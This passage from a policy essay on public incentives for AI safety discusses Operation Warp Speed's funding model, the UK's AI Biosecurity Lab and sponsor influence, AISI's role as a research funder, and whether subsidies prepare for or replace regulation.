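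A single body that does several of these jobs can also have conflicts of interest. For example, if AISI judged a prize for evaluation software, it might have to compare the entries with its own tool, Inspect. An outside panel could judge the prize instead, but its members would probably come from the same small field.

### Operation Warp Speed

The American Covid vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, is the best-known case of a government combining push funding with advance purchases. It started in May 2020 with about $10 billion, which grew to about $18 billion by October. The government gave Moderna nearly $1 billion for development and trials, and agreed to pay about $1.5 billion more for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, but the government promised to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, only if regulators authorised its vaccine.

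Several public bodies contributed to the result. NIH scientists had helped design Moderna's vaccine. The Food and Drug Administration said in June 2020 that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective, so companies knew the standard before their large trials began. The government also used its legal powers to move vaccine makers ahead of other customers for scarce materials, because money alone could not have produced them in time.

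Regulators authorised three of the programme's six vaccines within ten months: Pfizer's on 11 December 2020, Moderna's a week later and Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021. Others arrived late or never won American authorisation, which is to be expected when a programme backs several candidates before anyone knows which will work. Production fell short of the original goal of 300 million doses by January 2021. By the end of that month, Pfizer and Moderna had released only about 64 million.

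It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway. Pfizer could fund its own trials and could expect every rich country to want a vaccine. Moderna had never brought a product to market, so the development money probably mattered much more to it. Frontier developers resemble Pfizer, and a start-up making verification devices resembles Moderna.

The two kinds of funding can be combined for the data centre device discussed earlier, which had an upfront cost of $40 million, a 50% chance of success and 5,000 subsidized units. With a purchase commitment alone, the sponsor had to promise $80 million. If a grant covers $30 million of the upfront cost, the company risks only $10 million, and the minimum top-up $T$ satisfies

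$$0.5 \times 5{,}000 \times T = \$10\text{m}, \quad \text{so} \quad T = \$4{,}000$$

The sponsor now promises $20 million in top-ups. Its expected cost is still $40 million ($30 million for the grant plus half of $20 million), but a much smaller company can afford to take part. In exchange, taxpayers lose $30 million instead of nothing if the device fails.

Vaccines had advantages that most AI safety work lacks. Everyone agreed on what a vaccine should do, a respected regulator could check it, and the government knew people needed the doses. A verification device might come to meet those conditions, but an alignment method would not, since people don't even agree on what it should do.

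### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026, the UK announced a laboratory that combines public and private resources. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million from the government, £100 million in computing and model credits from OpenAI, and up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support from Anthropic. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and the government also hopes to attract philanthropic money. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), it is part of a £165 million initiative, and the other £65 million will go to disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.

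The £300 million headline figure overstates what the lab can spend, because the lab can't use credits to pay biologists or buy laboratory equipment. The credits also probably cost the companies less than their face value, since a developer's main expense in providing them is running a model it has already built, and unused credits cost almost nothing. Still, the lab would otherwise have to buy some of this access with public money, and trusted access to specialised biology models may not be available to ordinary customers.

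The government says the lab will be an independent nonprofit. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to two-thirds of its resources, counted at face value, whereas regulators and industry have typically each paid about half of the Health Effects Institute's costs. The danger of sponsor influence is smaller here because the lab's main job is to fight disease, not to judge its sponsors' products. Both companies would like the lab to succeed and have little reason to suppress an early warning of an outbreak.

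But the lab's remit also covers biological risks that AI makes worse. If its scientists found that an OpenAI model made it much easier to produce a dangerous virus, they would have to report on a company that supplies up to a third of their resources and could decline to renew them. Questions like that should go to AISI, which depends on OpenAI for access but gets its core budget from the government.

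Free credits can also influence which methods the lab uses. If it can spend £200 million only on AI models, it will be tempted to use them even for problems where more laboratory tests or better sewage sampling would work faster. The scientific advisory committee could guard against this, although the government plans to draw some of the committee's expertise from industry. It would help if the companies guaranteed their credits for a fixed number of years and had no say over publication or which projects go ahead.

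### Whether AISI should fund research

Cavanaugh and Camilleri oppose AISI becoming a research funder because they consider its technical staff its most critical asset and want them to work where AISI adds something unique. For large projects on subjects such as verification, they propose that AISI work with ARIA and help ARIA set priorities.

A rough calculation suggests that the Alignment Project takes a small but noticeable share of AISI's time. It assumes that each of the 800 applications took two reviewers an hour each, that AISI's researchers spent two days with each of the 101 shortlisted teams, and that each of the 60 funded projects takes half a day a month. These times are guesses, but they add up to between three and four person-years in the first year, or about 3% to 4% of AISI's 100 or more technical staff. The work probably falls on senior people who are the hardest to replace,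 but it lets AISI influence £27 million of research.

Grants also reach people whom AISI would struggle to hire. An economist at Yale or a mathematician in Pisa is unlikely to join the British civil service for two years, but may spend part of a sabbatical on an AI safety problem. This wider reach is a strong reason for AISI to stay involved in funding when a shortage of specialists limits what a safety programme can do.

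AISI doesn't have to run the whole process, however. ARIA or another research funder could handle the contracts, payments and reports, while AISI's researchers suggest problems and advise the teams. Splitting the work would also deal with a conflict of interest that Cavanaugh and Camilleri's staffing argument leaves out. Outside researchers are some of the people best qualified to criticise AISI's tests, and they will be more willing to do so if AISI does not decide on their next grant.

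### Incentives and later regulation

Arbel argues that incentives prepare the way for binding rules, because nobody yet knows enough about AI safety to write good requirements, and subsidies can pay for the research, tests and institutions that a later law would need. If several developers adopt a subsidized safeguard, it may also become the standard of "reasonable care" in court, where a judge can ask why another developer did without it. Arbel adds that incentives "foreclose nothing", so a government that uses them can still regulate later.

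His main example is the seat belt. Volvo made three-point belts standard in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars. By then manufacturers knew how to make a good belt, which must have made the law easier to write. But voluntary action had limits. Ford had offered belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage from them, and even with a good design that anyone could use, not every new American car had seat belts until the law required them.

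The opposite view is that incentives replace rules. A politician who has voted for a safety tax credit can claim to have dealt with the problem, and companies that receive the credit can argue that regulation would disrupt a successful partnership. When Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied Republicans for its credit in 2025, the credit may have been the only realistic choice, but it also gave Republicans an alternative to regulating.

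Another of Arbel's examples supports this worry. The US workplace safety agency runs a voluntary programme for employers with good safety records, whose injury rates are about 50% below their industry averages. Careful employers are more likely to join, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the programme. More importantly, the programme supplements safety rules that apply to every employer, and one of its rewards is exemption from routine inspections. An incentive can therefore reduce enforcement even where binding rules exist.

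Incentives are most likely to replace regulation when one law contains both a subsidy and a limit on other rules. If Obernolte's broader bill on CAISSI passed with its override of state AI laws, states might no longer be able to turn CAISSI's findings into requirements. Arbel's claim that incentives rule nothing out holds only if lawmakers keep subsidies separate from such limits.

A legislature can make preparation more likely by giving subsidies an end date and deciding in advance what will follow. It could, for example, pay developers for three years to install a monitoring system, have AISI test whether the system works, and then require every large developer to use it unless it failed the tests. Companies would oppose the requirement more strongly than the payments, so the legislature should put both into law before the payments begin.
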